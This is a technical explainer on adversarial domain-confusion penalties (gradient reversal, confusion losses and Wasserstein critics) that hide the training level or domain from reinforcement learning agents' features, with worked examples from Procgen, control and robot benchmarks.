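# Adversarial penalties that hide the level or domain from a reinforcement learning agent's features

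## What does it mean for an agent to hide which level it is in?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Agents trained on a small set of game levels, backgrounds or simulators often do well there and badly elsewhere. One cause is that the agent's neural network learns to tell the training environments apart and ties its behaviour to details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a wall. A domain-confusion penalty is one remedy. It adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict the environment from the agent's internal features, and it also trains the agent to produce features that make this prediction as hard as possible. If this works, the features no longer reveal which level the agent is in, and behaviour based on them is more likely to carry over to new levels.

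### The parts of an agent

At every step the environment is in some state. In cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the state consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The agent receives an observation, often an image, and picks an action; the environment then pays out a reward and moves to its next state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions given what the agent observes. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards

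r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 50 steps adds about 6 to the return.

An agent that works from images usually has three parts. The encoder, the first layers of the network, turns an observation into features, a vector of numbers written Z. The policy network, often called the actor, turns features into action probabilities, and the value network, often called the critic, uses them to predict future reward. The actor and critic can share one encoder or each have their own. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice in detail, because choosing an action and predicting reward require different information.

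Two training algorithms recur throughout the research on these penalties. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is on-policy, meaning it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes of updates over it, and then collects a new batch. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the action probabilities far from those of the policy that gathered the data. Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is off-policy, and repeatedly reuses past experience stored in a replay buffer. Its objective adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration. A discriminator therefore trains on fresh observations from the latest policy under PPO, but on a mixture from many older policies under SAC.

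### Levels as contexts

Studying generalisation requires a collection of related MDPs. The usual formalism is the contextual MDP, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) defined in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They were motivated by websites whose visitors respond differently according to age, gender and device. These factors affect the whole visit, do not change during it, and may be unobserved. Each value of this context defines a separate MDP, and all of the MDPs share the same states and actions.

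*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to deep reinforcement learning. The full state is a pair (s, c). At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c) and then a starting state from p(s | c). A transition from (s, c) to (s′, c′) has probability zero if c′ differs from c, so the context stays fixed throughout the episode. In a computer game, the context is typically the seed, the integer from which the program builds the map. A level is one instance of a task, specified by its context. Domain is a broader term for any group of observations that a penalty tries to make indistinguishable from another group, such as observations from one level, background or simulator, or from the real world.

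Training and testing on different levels means training and testing on different sets of contexts. The generalisation gap is the agent's expected return on the training levels minus its expected return on the unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues warn against judging an agent by this gap alone, since an agent that acts at random scores equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. The warning is especially relevant to penalties on features, because a penalty can narrow the gap by lowering the training score without changing the test score.

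### When only the appearance changes

A contextual MDP does not limit what the context can change, whether the rewards, the physics, the starting position, the look of the scene, or all of them together. Most arguments for hiding the level rely on a much narrower case, the block MDP.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) gave the original definition. The environment has a hidden state s, which evolves according to p(s′ | s, a), and the agent sees an observation x drawn from an emission distribution q(x | s). The key assumption is that each observation could have come from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and a perfect decoding function exists that maps every observation back to its state. Du and colleagues concede that the assumption looks severe, but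 it makes the problem much smaller. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent with a good decoder faces a problem with only as many states as there are hidden states, however many different images it sees.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the definition to a family of environments that share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but each have their own emission function. It also requires that if the same observation can occur in two environments, it comes from the same hidden state in both. The paper's example is a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes every image from the robot's camera, but not where the plates are or how dirty they are.

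The assumption matters because of an argument in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (Roy and Konidaris, 2020), which considers two versions of cartpole. One shows a green cart and pole on a pink background, and the other shows a brown cart and a green pole on a green background. Both have the same physics and the same reward of one point for each step with the pole upright, so the best action depends on the position and motion of the cart and pole, not on the colours. Each version has a decoder that maps its images to states. Because no image stands for two different states, the two decoders can be combined into one that accepts images from either version, and a policy that is optimal given its output is optimal in both. One set of features can therefore serve every domain in the family, and a policy that has those features would do no better if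 it were also given the domain.

That conclusion is about what exists and does not guarantee that a network will learn it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can become arbitrarily hard when the environments have no observations in common. An encoder may decode every training background perfectly and still produce meaningless features on a new one. The argument also fails when levels differ in more than appearance. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, the context sets physical properties such as gravity or friction, so the right action can depend on the context.

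### Procgen and the control tasks

Much of the evidence on these penalties comes from two families of benchmarks, which stand at different distances from the block MDP.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games. A program generates each level from a seed, including its layout, its artwork, and where and when other characters appear. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. In the standard easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full distribution of levels; the hard setting allows 500 levels and 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfit to small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the generalisation gap could take as many as 10,000 levels.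 In another experiment, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen levels differ in much more than appearance. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) lists differences in backgrounds, dynamics, layouts, and the positions, shapes and colours of objects. Hiding the level therefore takes more care than hiding only the background.

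The second family comes closer to the wallpaper case. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of movement tasks for simulated bodies, including a walker, a cheetah and a cartpole. Originally, every image has the same plain background. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) replaced that background with natural videos and varied the colours and camera position, but left the physics unchanged. Even the best agents trained on the plain version lost half their score when a new background made up less than a tenth of the blend with the old one, although they tolerated fairly large changes of colour. Training on more videos, up to 60, raised the score on 30 unseen videos at first, but the score then levelled off.

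Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, built a related benchmark in which the agent trains in one fixed environment and meets random colours or video backgrounds only at test time. Their control agents receive three consecutive frames as a single observation. A still picture of a swinging pole does not show how fast it swings, so if each observation were a single frame, the same image could belong to many hidden states, and the block assumption would fail even if the background never changed.

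### How much do the features reveal?

Whether features hide the level is a matter of degree, and mutual information measures the degree. For features Z and level identity L, Garcin and colleagues use the standard definition

I(Z;L) = Σ p(z, l) log [ p(z, l) / ( p(z) p(l) ) ]

with the sum running over all combinations of feature values and levels (an integral replaces the sum where the features are continuous). The quantity is zero when features and level are statistically independent. It equals the uncertainty about the level before anyone looks at the features, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

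Raileanu and Fergus describe two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. One is short and begins against a black background, and the other is longer and begins against a blue one. A network that predicts future reward can use the colour, since the goal is nearer in the black level. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent spends equal time in both levels, that each keeps its colour throughout, and that the encoder outputs a single feature which is either 0 or 1. Before seeing the feature, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about which level the agent is in. If the feature records the background colour, it removes that uncertainty, and I(Z;L) is one bit. If it records whether a bomb lies ahead, and a bomb lies ahead half of the time in either level, the observer learns nothing about the level and I(Z;L) is zero.

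Now suppose a bomb lies ahead in 75% of the steps in the black level and 25% of the steps in the blue one. The feature is the same as before and still describes only the task, but an observer who sees it can guess the level correctly three times out of four, and I(Z;L) is about 0.19 bits. The level information comes from the state-visitation distribution, which is how often the policy reaches each state in a given domain. A penalty that drives this information to zero must change the feature.

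Garcin and colleagues also give a reason to want little level information in the policy network's features. They prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the square root of that information and shrinks as the number of training levels rises. Because this is only an upper bound, an agent whose features identify every training level may still generalise well.

### Three settings for one penalty

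Researchers apply the penalty in settings that differ in what the agent may see before the test. In all of them, the training objective has the same general form, with the encoder minimising the ordinary control loss plus a weight λ times a term that falls as the discriminator's task becomes harder.

The setting closest to the method's origins has one source domain, where the agent trains with rewards, and one target domain, from which it has only observations. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), by Ganin and Lempitsky, trained image classifiers in a similar setting, with labelled source pictures and unlabelled target pictures, and introduced gradient reversal to confuse the discriminator. Roy and Konidaris applied this approach to control. Their agent plays in the source domain and has a buffer of unordered target images, without rewards or any indication of which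 source image each one matches. The discriminator compares the domain where the agent trains with the one where it needs to perform well.

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent without access to the target domain. The agent learns control tasks with four different backgrounds while a discriminator guesses which of the four each observation came from, and it is then tested on two new backgrounds. Procgen poses the same kind of problem when agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full distribution. Success now also depends on whether features that hide the differences between known backgrounds will hide a new one, which they may not. Kirk and colleagues reserve the term zero-shot generalisation for problems of this type, and exclude methods that use any data from the test environment.

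In the third situation, which comes from robotics, the source domain is a simulator and the target is the real world. Images from the target domain may be available in advance, as they are to Roy and Konidaris's agent, but the domains rarely differ only in appearance. Kirk and colleagues describe the move from simulation to reality as a change of context that generally affects the dynamics, the observations and the state distribution, but probably not the reward. The block MDP is therefore at best an approximation.

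In all of these settings, a discriminator's failure shows only that it could not distinguish the domains. It does not show whether the penalty removed only irrelevant visual details, such as wallpaper, or also facts about the state that are more common in one domain than in another. Nor does it show whether the agent controls its environment any worse without that information.

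## How does an encoder learn to fool a domain classifier?

A neural network learns by gradient descent. Each training step computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Backpropagation then works back from the output to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers it. A discriminator complicates this because its own weights should change to lower its classification loss, while the encoder's weights should change to raise that same loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced the gradient reversal layer, which makes both changes in one ordinary training step.

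### The gradient reversal layer

The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights. In an agent, a training step starts with a batch of observations, each labeled with its domain. The encoder turns them into features, which go directly to the value or policy network and also, through the reversal layer, to the discriminator. In this forward direction, the layer's output equals its input. The discriminator assigns a probability to each domain. Its loss, L_D, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true domain.

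The gradient of L_D then travels back. It passes first through the discriminator, whose weights change in the usual way, so that its guesses improve. At the reversal layer the gradient is multiplied by −λ, and the encoder adds the result to the gradient of its control loss, L_C. If μ is the learning rate and θ_D and θ_E are the weights of the discriminator and the encoder, the updates are

θ_D ← θ_D − μ ∂L_D/∂θ_D

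θ_E ← θ_E − μ ( ∂L_C/∂θ_E − λ ∂L_D/∂θ_E )

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number z, and the discriminator computes the probability p that an observation comes from the source domain as σ(wz), where w is its only weight and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a source observation with z = 2 and w = 1, p is 0.88. The gradient of the loss is about −0.24 with respect to w and −0.12 with respect to z. Gradient descent therefore raises w, which increases p. Without gradient reversal, it would also raise z and make the source domain easier to recognise. Reversal with λ = 1 changes the encoder's gradient to +0.12, which lowers z towards 0, where p is 0.5. Reversal also raises negative z values for target observations, so the two domains move closer together.

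Ganin and Lempitsky tested the reversal layer on image classifiers. In one test, the labelled training images were handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and the network had to classify digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Its accuracy was 57% without the layer and 81% with it, compared with 99% for a network trained on labelled images of the blended digits. The method failed to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, but it helped in the opposite direction.

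Early in training the discriminator has learned little, and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually from 0 to 1:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10t)) − 1

where t is the fraction of training completed. The rise is steep at first: λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.91 after three tenths. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the extended account of the method, add that only the encoder's update uses this ramp. The discriminator trains at full strength from the start. They did not tune the schedule, but it has lasted: *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) still uses it to hide which program generated a sound clip.

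### What the encoder minimises

The two updates look for a solution to a min-max problem, in which the encoder and the control networks minimise, and the discriminator maximises, the same quantity:

min over encoder and control networks, max over discriminator, of L_C − λL_D

Because L_D has a minus sign, maximising over the discriminator means making its classification loss as small as possible.

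Suppose there are two equally likely domains, whose features have the distributions p_S(z) in the source and p_T(z) in the target. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability for the source, its loss is

L_D = −½ E_S[log D(z)] − ½ E_T[log(1 − D(z))]

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target features. For a fixed encoder, the best possible discriminator outputs the true proportion of source observations at each feature value:

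D*(z) = p_S(z) / ( p_S(z) + p_T(z) )

If a feature value is three times as common in the source as in the target, for instance, the best output is 0.75. Let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, ½(p_S + p_T). Substituting D* into the loss gives

L_D* = log 2 − [ ½ KL(p_S ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_T ‖ m) ]

where KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) under p. The expression in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap at all. An encoder that raises the loss of an optimal discriminator therefore lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains' features.

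The optimal discriminator's loss is the uncertainty about the level that remains once the features are known. With K equally likely levels, this loss equals log K − I(Z;L), where I(Z;L) is the mutual information between the features Z and the level L. Against an optimal discriminator, gradient reversal would therefore minimise exactly this mutual information.

Real discriminators are imperfect, so their loss is higher than that of D* and underestimates the level information. An encoder can raise that loss by moving the information to where the current discriminator does not detect it. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) accounts for this in its evaluation by treating the discriminator as only a stand-in for an unknown adversary, and training a new adversary on the finished, frozen features to measure what information they still contain.

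Even a perfect discriminator compares only the overall distributions of features, so fooling it achieves only what is known as marginal alignment. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* that matching these distributions does not necessarily match the classes within them. In cartpole, an encoder could give a pole leaning left in the green version the same features as a pole leaning right in the brown version. If both positions were equally common, the discriminator could not tell the versions apart, but the policy would push the cart the wrong way in one of them. Rewards in both domains would expose the mistake, but an agent that has only unrewarded images from the target domain gets no such correction.

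The theory that motivated the method has a similar condition. Ganin and colleagues start from a bound, due to Ben-David and others, on a classifier's error in the target domain. Apart from terms for sample size and model complexity, the bound is the sum of the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can separate the domains, and a term at least as large as the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. Making the domains inseparable therefore does not help if no single classifier works well in both. Transfer can also work when the domains are easy to separate. On a collection of product reviews, Ganin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding about denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to restore corrupted inputs. The autoencoder's features helped classifiers transfer, even though the domains were easier to separate using those features than using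 the raw data. Adding the adversarial penalty to the features made the domains harder to separate and further improved accuracy in most of the twelve transfer tasks.

### Reversed, flipped and confused

Gradient reversal has a weakness when the domains start far apart. The discriminator quickly becomes almost perfect, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays near its maximum of log 2, and small changes to the encoder barely affect it. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, identify this vanishing gradient as the main problem with the reversed loss, and the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) repeats the criticism. (Changing the measure of distance is another response, and the Wasserstein penalties take that route.)

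Two other encoder losses leave the discriminator's training unchanged. Flipped labels train the encoder to make the discriminator assign the observation to the wrong domain, while a confusion loss trains it to make the discriminator assign equal probability to both. The losses differ in their gradient with respect to the logit a, which the discriminator converts into its probability p = σ(a) for the true domain. For one observation and a penalty weight of 1, the three losses compare as follows.

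| Encoder loss | Formula | Size of gradient on the logit | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | log p | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels | −log(1 − p) | p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Confusion | −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) | distance of p from 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The formulas follow because the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). For example, the derivative of log p is p(1 − p)/p, or 1 − p.

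When the discriminator is 99% sure of the right answer, the encoder has the most to change, but the reversed loss produces a gradient of only 0.01 at the discriminator's logit. Flipping the labels makes this gradient 99 times as large, and the confusion loss makes it 49 times as large. All three gradients reach the encoder through the discriminator's weights, so none has any effect if the discriminator's output doesn't depend on the features.

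It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ganin and Lempitsky tried flipping the labels, expecting stronger early gradients, but found no significant improvement on their image tasks. One possible reason is that the discriminator may never reach 99% confidence if the encoder is trained against it from early on.

The reversed and flipped losses train the encoder to fool the discriminator, while the confusion loss trains it to make the discriminator uncertain. At p = 0.5, the reversed and flipped losses still have a gradient of 0.5, because both keep falling as p drops towards zero. For any single observation, they are lowest when the discriminator is confidently wrong. But a discriminator that always picks the wrong one of two domains reveals the domain perfectly, since anyone can reverse its answers. The confusion loss reaches its minimum at p = 0.5, and its gradient changes direction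 below that point.

An encoder trained to make the discriminator give wrong answers depends on the discriminator to correct it. When source features cross to the target side, the discriminator reverses its prediction and the encoder has to push them back. Tzeng and colleagues warned in 2017 that flipped labels lead to this kind of oscillation when both feature distributions are moving. Their method avoids it by freezing the source encoder and training a separate encoder for the target, so that only the target distribution moves. *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) describes this method, too, as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, although strictly the identity holds for the reversed loss, and flipped labels share only its fixed point. An agent that learns from several domains at once usually has a single encoder, so all of its feature distributions move together.

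The confusion loss comes from the 2015 paper by Tzeng and colleagues. It needs two alternating updates, one that improves the discriminator with the encoder fixed and one that trains the encoder to confuse the discriminator with the discriminator's weights fixed. It can't use the convenient single pass of gradient reversal, because the encoder and discriminator have different losses rather than the same loss with opposite signs.

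### Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Li and colleagues applied gradient reversal to agents that never see the target domain. Their method, DARL, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC) with randomly cropped images. An encoder with four convolutional layers compresses three stacked frames into 50 features. The value network and the encoder train together, while the policy network uses the same features but sends no gradient back to the encoder. The penalty and the need to predict future reward therefore shape the features.

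The discriminator has one hidden layer of 100 units and an output for each of the four training backgrounds. The joint loss is the value loss plus β times the discriminator's loss. The reversal layer multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the effective penalty weight on the encoder is βλ. DARL increases λ over the first million environment steps using Ganin and Lempitsky's ramp, which brings it to 0.46 after 100,000 steps.

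Li and colleagues trained agents on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three random seeds. They used four still images as training backgrounds and two others, with different colours and line shapes, for testing. DARL had a smaller generalisation gap than ordinary SAC and higher test rewards on all four tasks. SAC trained on the same four backgrounds with the same cropping, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than one with an agent trained on a single background would.

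In a harder test, Li and colleagues ran the same trained agents with moving backgrounds, including natural videos and coloured balls. For each agent, they measured how far the average features in each new environment were from those in training. On cheetah-run, in which a simulated cheetah has to run fast, SAC lost 74.1% of its performance in the environment furthest from training in its feature space, and DARL lost 23.5% in the one furthest away in its own. These may be different environments, so the two percentages may not compare the agents on the same background.

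DARL's features for different backgrounds also overlapped in two-dimensional plots, while SAC's formed separate groups. However, such plots are weak evidence that DARL's features no longer contain background information.

Li and colleagues then replaced gradient reversal with a confusion loss. This variant also narrowed the generalisation gap, but its test rewards were slightly lower and more variable. If vanishing gradients were a problem for gradient reversal, the confusion loss should have had an advantage, particularly since the ramp gives the discriminator time to learn before the penalty acts strongly on the encoder. The ablation compares rewards, not the discriminator's confidence, so it cannot show whether gradients vanished. The formula printed for the variant also sums the losses for the four backgrounds, whereas Tzeng and colleagues' original averages them. At the same weight,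 the summed penalty is four times as strong, so part of the difference in reward may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

Gradient reversal slowed training less than alternating updates did. For one training episode of 500 actions on the walker task, with an update after each action, SAC without the penalty took 20.4 seconds. DARL, which uses the reversal layer, took 23.4 seconds, about 15% longer. The confusion variant, which uses alternating updates, took 30.3 seconds, nearly 50% longer than SAC.

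The evidence is limited to three seeds, four training backgrounds and two still test backgrounds in a single simulator. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because every background has the same physics and rewards, and a policy that ignores the background visits the same states equally often in front of each one. The encoder can therefore remove all the information the discriminator uses without losing any that the agent needs.

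### From four labels to 200

On Procgen, the obvious domain label is the level, and the standard easy setting has 200 levels. Using them as labels gives the discriminator 200 outputs, which changes the training problem but not the reversal layer.

A discriminator that guesses at random is right 25% of the time with four backgrounds and 0.5% of the time with 200 levels, so even 5% accuracy on 200 levels is ten times chance. Having more levels also leaves fewer examples of each in a batch. A batch of 128 observations, the size Ganin and colleagues used for images, would contain 32 from each of four equally common backgrounds, but on average less than one from each of 200 levels.

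The three encoder losses also differ more when there are 200 levels. Flipping a label no longer has a simple meaning, because each level has 199 wrong labels. The reversed loss lowers the logit of the true level and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability the discriminator already assigns to that level. It therefore pushes an observation hardest towards the other level it most resembles. The discriminator might then confuse two similar mazes with each other but still easily distinguish both from the other 198.

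The confusion loss pushes each probability towards 1/200. Its gradient on the true level's logit is p − 0.005, which is 0.985 when p is 0.99 and zero when the discriminator is at chance. The reversed loss gives a gradient of 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.995 at chance. With many levels, the reversed loss therefore pushes on the logit almost as hard as it can when the discriminator is already at chance. Li and colleagues' version of the confusion loss would have a different problem, because it sums over levels and would be 50 times as strong with 200 levels as with four unless its weight were reduced to match.

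The larger difficulty is that the label can depend on information the agent needs. *DRED* (2024) measured level information in Procgen agents by training a linear classifier to identify the level from the last layer shared by the policy and value networks. No gradient flowed back into the agent, so the classifier did not act as a penalty. A penalty would send the gradient back reversed, training the encoder to hide whatever identifies a level. In a maze game that includes the layout, so a perfect penalty would remove information the agent needs to find its way. DARL's discriminator instead told domains apart by their backgrounds, which the agent did not need.

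There may also be less to gain. The bound that Garcin and colleagues prove limits the generalisation gap to at most

√( 2D² I(Z;L) / N )

where N is the number of training levels, D is the width of the range of possible returns, and Z here stands for the policy network's features. If those features identify every training level perfectly, I(Z;L) is the natural logarithm of N. The bound is then 0.83D for four levels and 0.23D for 200. Hiding the level completely lowers it to zero in both cases, but with 200 levels the worst case was already much better.

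### Hiding the hand and the task from robot policies

More recent work on agents has mostly kept the number of labels small and moved to robots that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Many of these robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The reversal layer works the same way in these models, but the error in predicting the demonstrated movements replaces the control loss.

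Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDex*, trained a policy on demonstrations by human hands, robot hands and simple grippers. A discriminator predicts which kind of hand appears, and gradient reversal trains the visual encoder to hide this information. When they removed the penalty, success on a physical robot fell from 50% to 15% with unfamiliar objects and from 60% to 30% in unfamiliar surroundings. On five familiar tasks, it fell by only 10 to 20 percentage points. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 20 trials per task, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

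Their discriminator also receives the joint state s, which is the current position of the hand and its joints. The encoder then has to hide only what the image reveals about the hand beyond what s already shows. It minimises I(Z;L | s), the information about the domain L that remains in the features Z once s is known. The encoder can therefore keep features that differ between hands only because the hands are in different positions. If s alone identifies the hand, an optimal discriminator can ignore the image, and the penalty then gives the encoder no gradient.

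*SCAR* (2026) uses gradient reversal to remove the type of robot from a learned representation of actions. It shows that a linear encoder that does this perfectly discards the directions along which the average representations of different robots differ. The proof assumes that the encoder still keeps distinct actions apart, which excludes the case where something the policy needs lies along a discarded direction.

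In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) hide a different label, the task. If a robot always practises one task from one camera angle and another task from a second, it can learn to choose the task by the view and ignore the instruction. Their discriminator predicts the task from the visual features, and the reversed gradient makes the view less reliable for identifying the task. When they swapped the camera angles in simulation, the penalty raised the success rate of a model called π₀ from 0% to 48% and reduced the share of trials in which it attempted the task that matched the view from 99% to 0%. Its success with the original pairings hardly changed. The newer π₀.₅ improved in only two of three training runs, and its average success with the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

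The discriminator's accuracy in these experiments fell to chance or below. With two possible tasks, accuracy below chance indicates that the classifier was fooled, not just uncertain. Linear probes trained on the finished features could still identify the task consistently. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the penalty kept changing how the features encoded the task without removing that information, so the instruction became the more stable signal for the policy to learn from. If they are right, the oscillation that Tzeng and colleagues warned about is part of why the method works.

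It also makes the penalty weight hard to set. In the same simulated test, the chosen weights ranged from 0.5 for π₀ to 12 for a smaller model, MiniVLA. Gerigk and colleagues picked them partly by looking at success with the camera angles swapped. That check isn't possible when an agent is meant for domains nobody has seen, and they leave open how to set the weight from the training conditions alone.

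## What changes when the penalty measures a Wasserstein distance?

Gradient reversal gives the encoder little useful gradient when the features of two domains do not overlap, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until they do. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the features are, so it falls as the domains approach each other, even before they overlap.

### Two parallel lines

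*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the difference with two vertical line segments in a plane, a horizontal distance d apart. Each of two distributions spreads its probability evenly along one of the segments. Whenever d is not zero, the segments have no point in common, so an ideal discriminator separates the distributions perfectly and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. At d = 0 the divergence drops to zero. Because it is constant everywhere else, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions is d, so it has a slope until the segments meet.

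Another name for it is the earth mover's distance. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other. A transport plan γ specifies how much mass moves from each point x to each point y, and moving mass costs its amount times the distance it travels:

W₁(P, Q) = min over plans γ of E_γ ‖x − y‖

For the two segments, the cheapest plan slides every point sideways by d.

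Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a better way to train generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns random noise into images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. They proved that for ordinary neural network generators, the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither property is guaranteed for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

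Features can reveal the domain completely even when the Wasserstein distance between domains is small. In the same example, two segments 0.001 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.001, but a classifier can still tell them apart every time. With two equally likely domains, the level information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is one full bit here. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the features. An encoder that halves every feature halves the distance without removing any information, and the policy network can undo the change by doubling the weights in its first layer. Only a distance of exactly zero guarantees that the features do not reveal the domain.

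### From transport plans to a Wasserstein critic

Searching through all possible transport plans is impractical. A classical result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, replaces that search with one over functions f that give each feature vector a score:

W₁(P_S, P_T) = max over f of E_S[f(z)] − E_T[f(z)]

The maximum covers only 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning those whose scores for any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. In the example, let the first segment lie at horizontal position 0 and the second at position d, and let f be minus the horizontal position. The average scores are 0 and −d, so their difference is d, which equals the Wasserstein distance. Without the Lipschitz constraint, there would be no maximum, because multiplying f by ever larger numbers would increase the difference without limit.

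No permitted f can make the difference between the two average scores larger than the true distance. For any transport plan, this difference is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the mass that moves from x to y. The constraint limits each f(x) − f(y) to ‖x − y‖, so the difference between the average scores cannot exceed the average distance the plan moves the mass. The true distance is the smallest such average over all plans. The theorem also says that the best f reaches this minimum, which is harder to prove.

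A Wasserstein critic is a neural network trained to find this f. It replaces the discriminator and outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Unlike a discriminator, it gives the encoder a more reliable gradient as it improves. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training the critic close to its optimum before each generator update, and they take five critic steps per update.

The encoder can still overshoot. In the parallel-lines example, the gradient has the same size however close the segments are, so a step of fixed size can carry one segment past the other. The Wasserstein critic then has to reverse its slope before the encoder can move the segment back.

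### Clipped weights and gradient penalties

The remaining problem is to keep a neural network 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. This limits the slope of f to some constant K, which depends on the clipping range and the architecture, so the network estimates K times the Wasserstein distance. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but kept it because it was simple and worked reasonably well.

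K can vary enormously. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, with every weight at one of the limits, 0.01 or −0.01, can stretch a vector by a factor of 5.12 if all the weights have the same sign. If the signs are random, the largest factor is typically about 0.45. Seven such layers in a row could multiply a slope by 92,000 in the first case, but by no more than about 0.004 in the second.

Arjovsky and colleagues could ignore the scaling factor K because a GAN's generator has no other loss. An agent's encoder also has a control loss, so the penalty's strength relative to that loss is effectively λK. This strength can therefore change as the critic's weights change, even if λ is constant.

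Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that, with weight clipping, gradients in a 12-layer network grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping limits they tried. Clipping also pushed most weights to one end of the allowed range or the other, and the critics learned very simple functions that missed the finer structure of the data. If the same happens with an agent's features, a clipped critic may detect a shift in one domain's features but miss a subtler difference in the shape of their distribution.

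Their alternative rests on a property of the optimal critic, whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere on the two distributions. They drop the clipping and add a gradient penalty to the critic's loss. Applied to source and target features, that loss is

E_T[f(z)] − E_S[f(z)] + 10 · E[ ( ‖∇f(ẑ)‖ − 1 )² ]

where each ẑ is a random point on the straight line between a source feature and a target feature. The penalty acts only at these sampled points, so it enforces the constraint approximately. Gulrajani and colleagues then trained 200 randomly chosen GAN architectures with this loss and with the standard one. At a middling threshold for image quality, 147 architectures succeeded only with the new loss, 42 succeeded with both, 11 failed with both, and none succeeded only with the standard loss.

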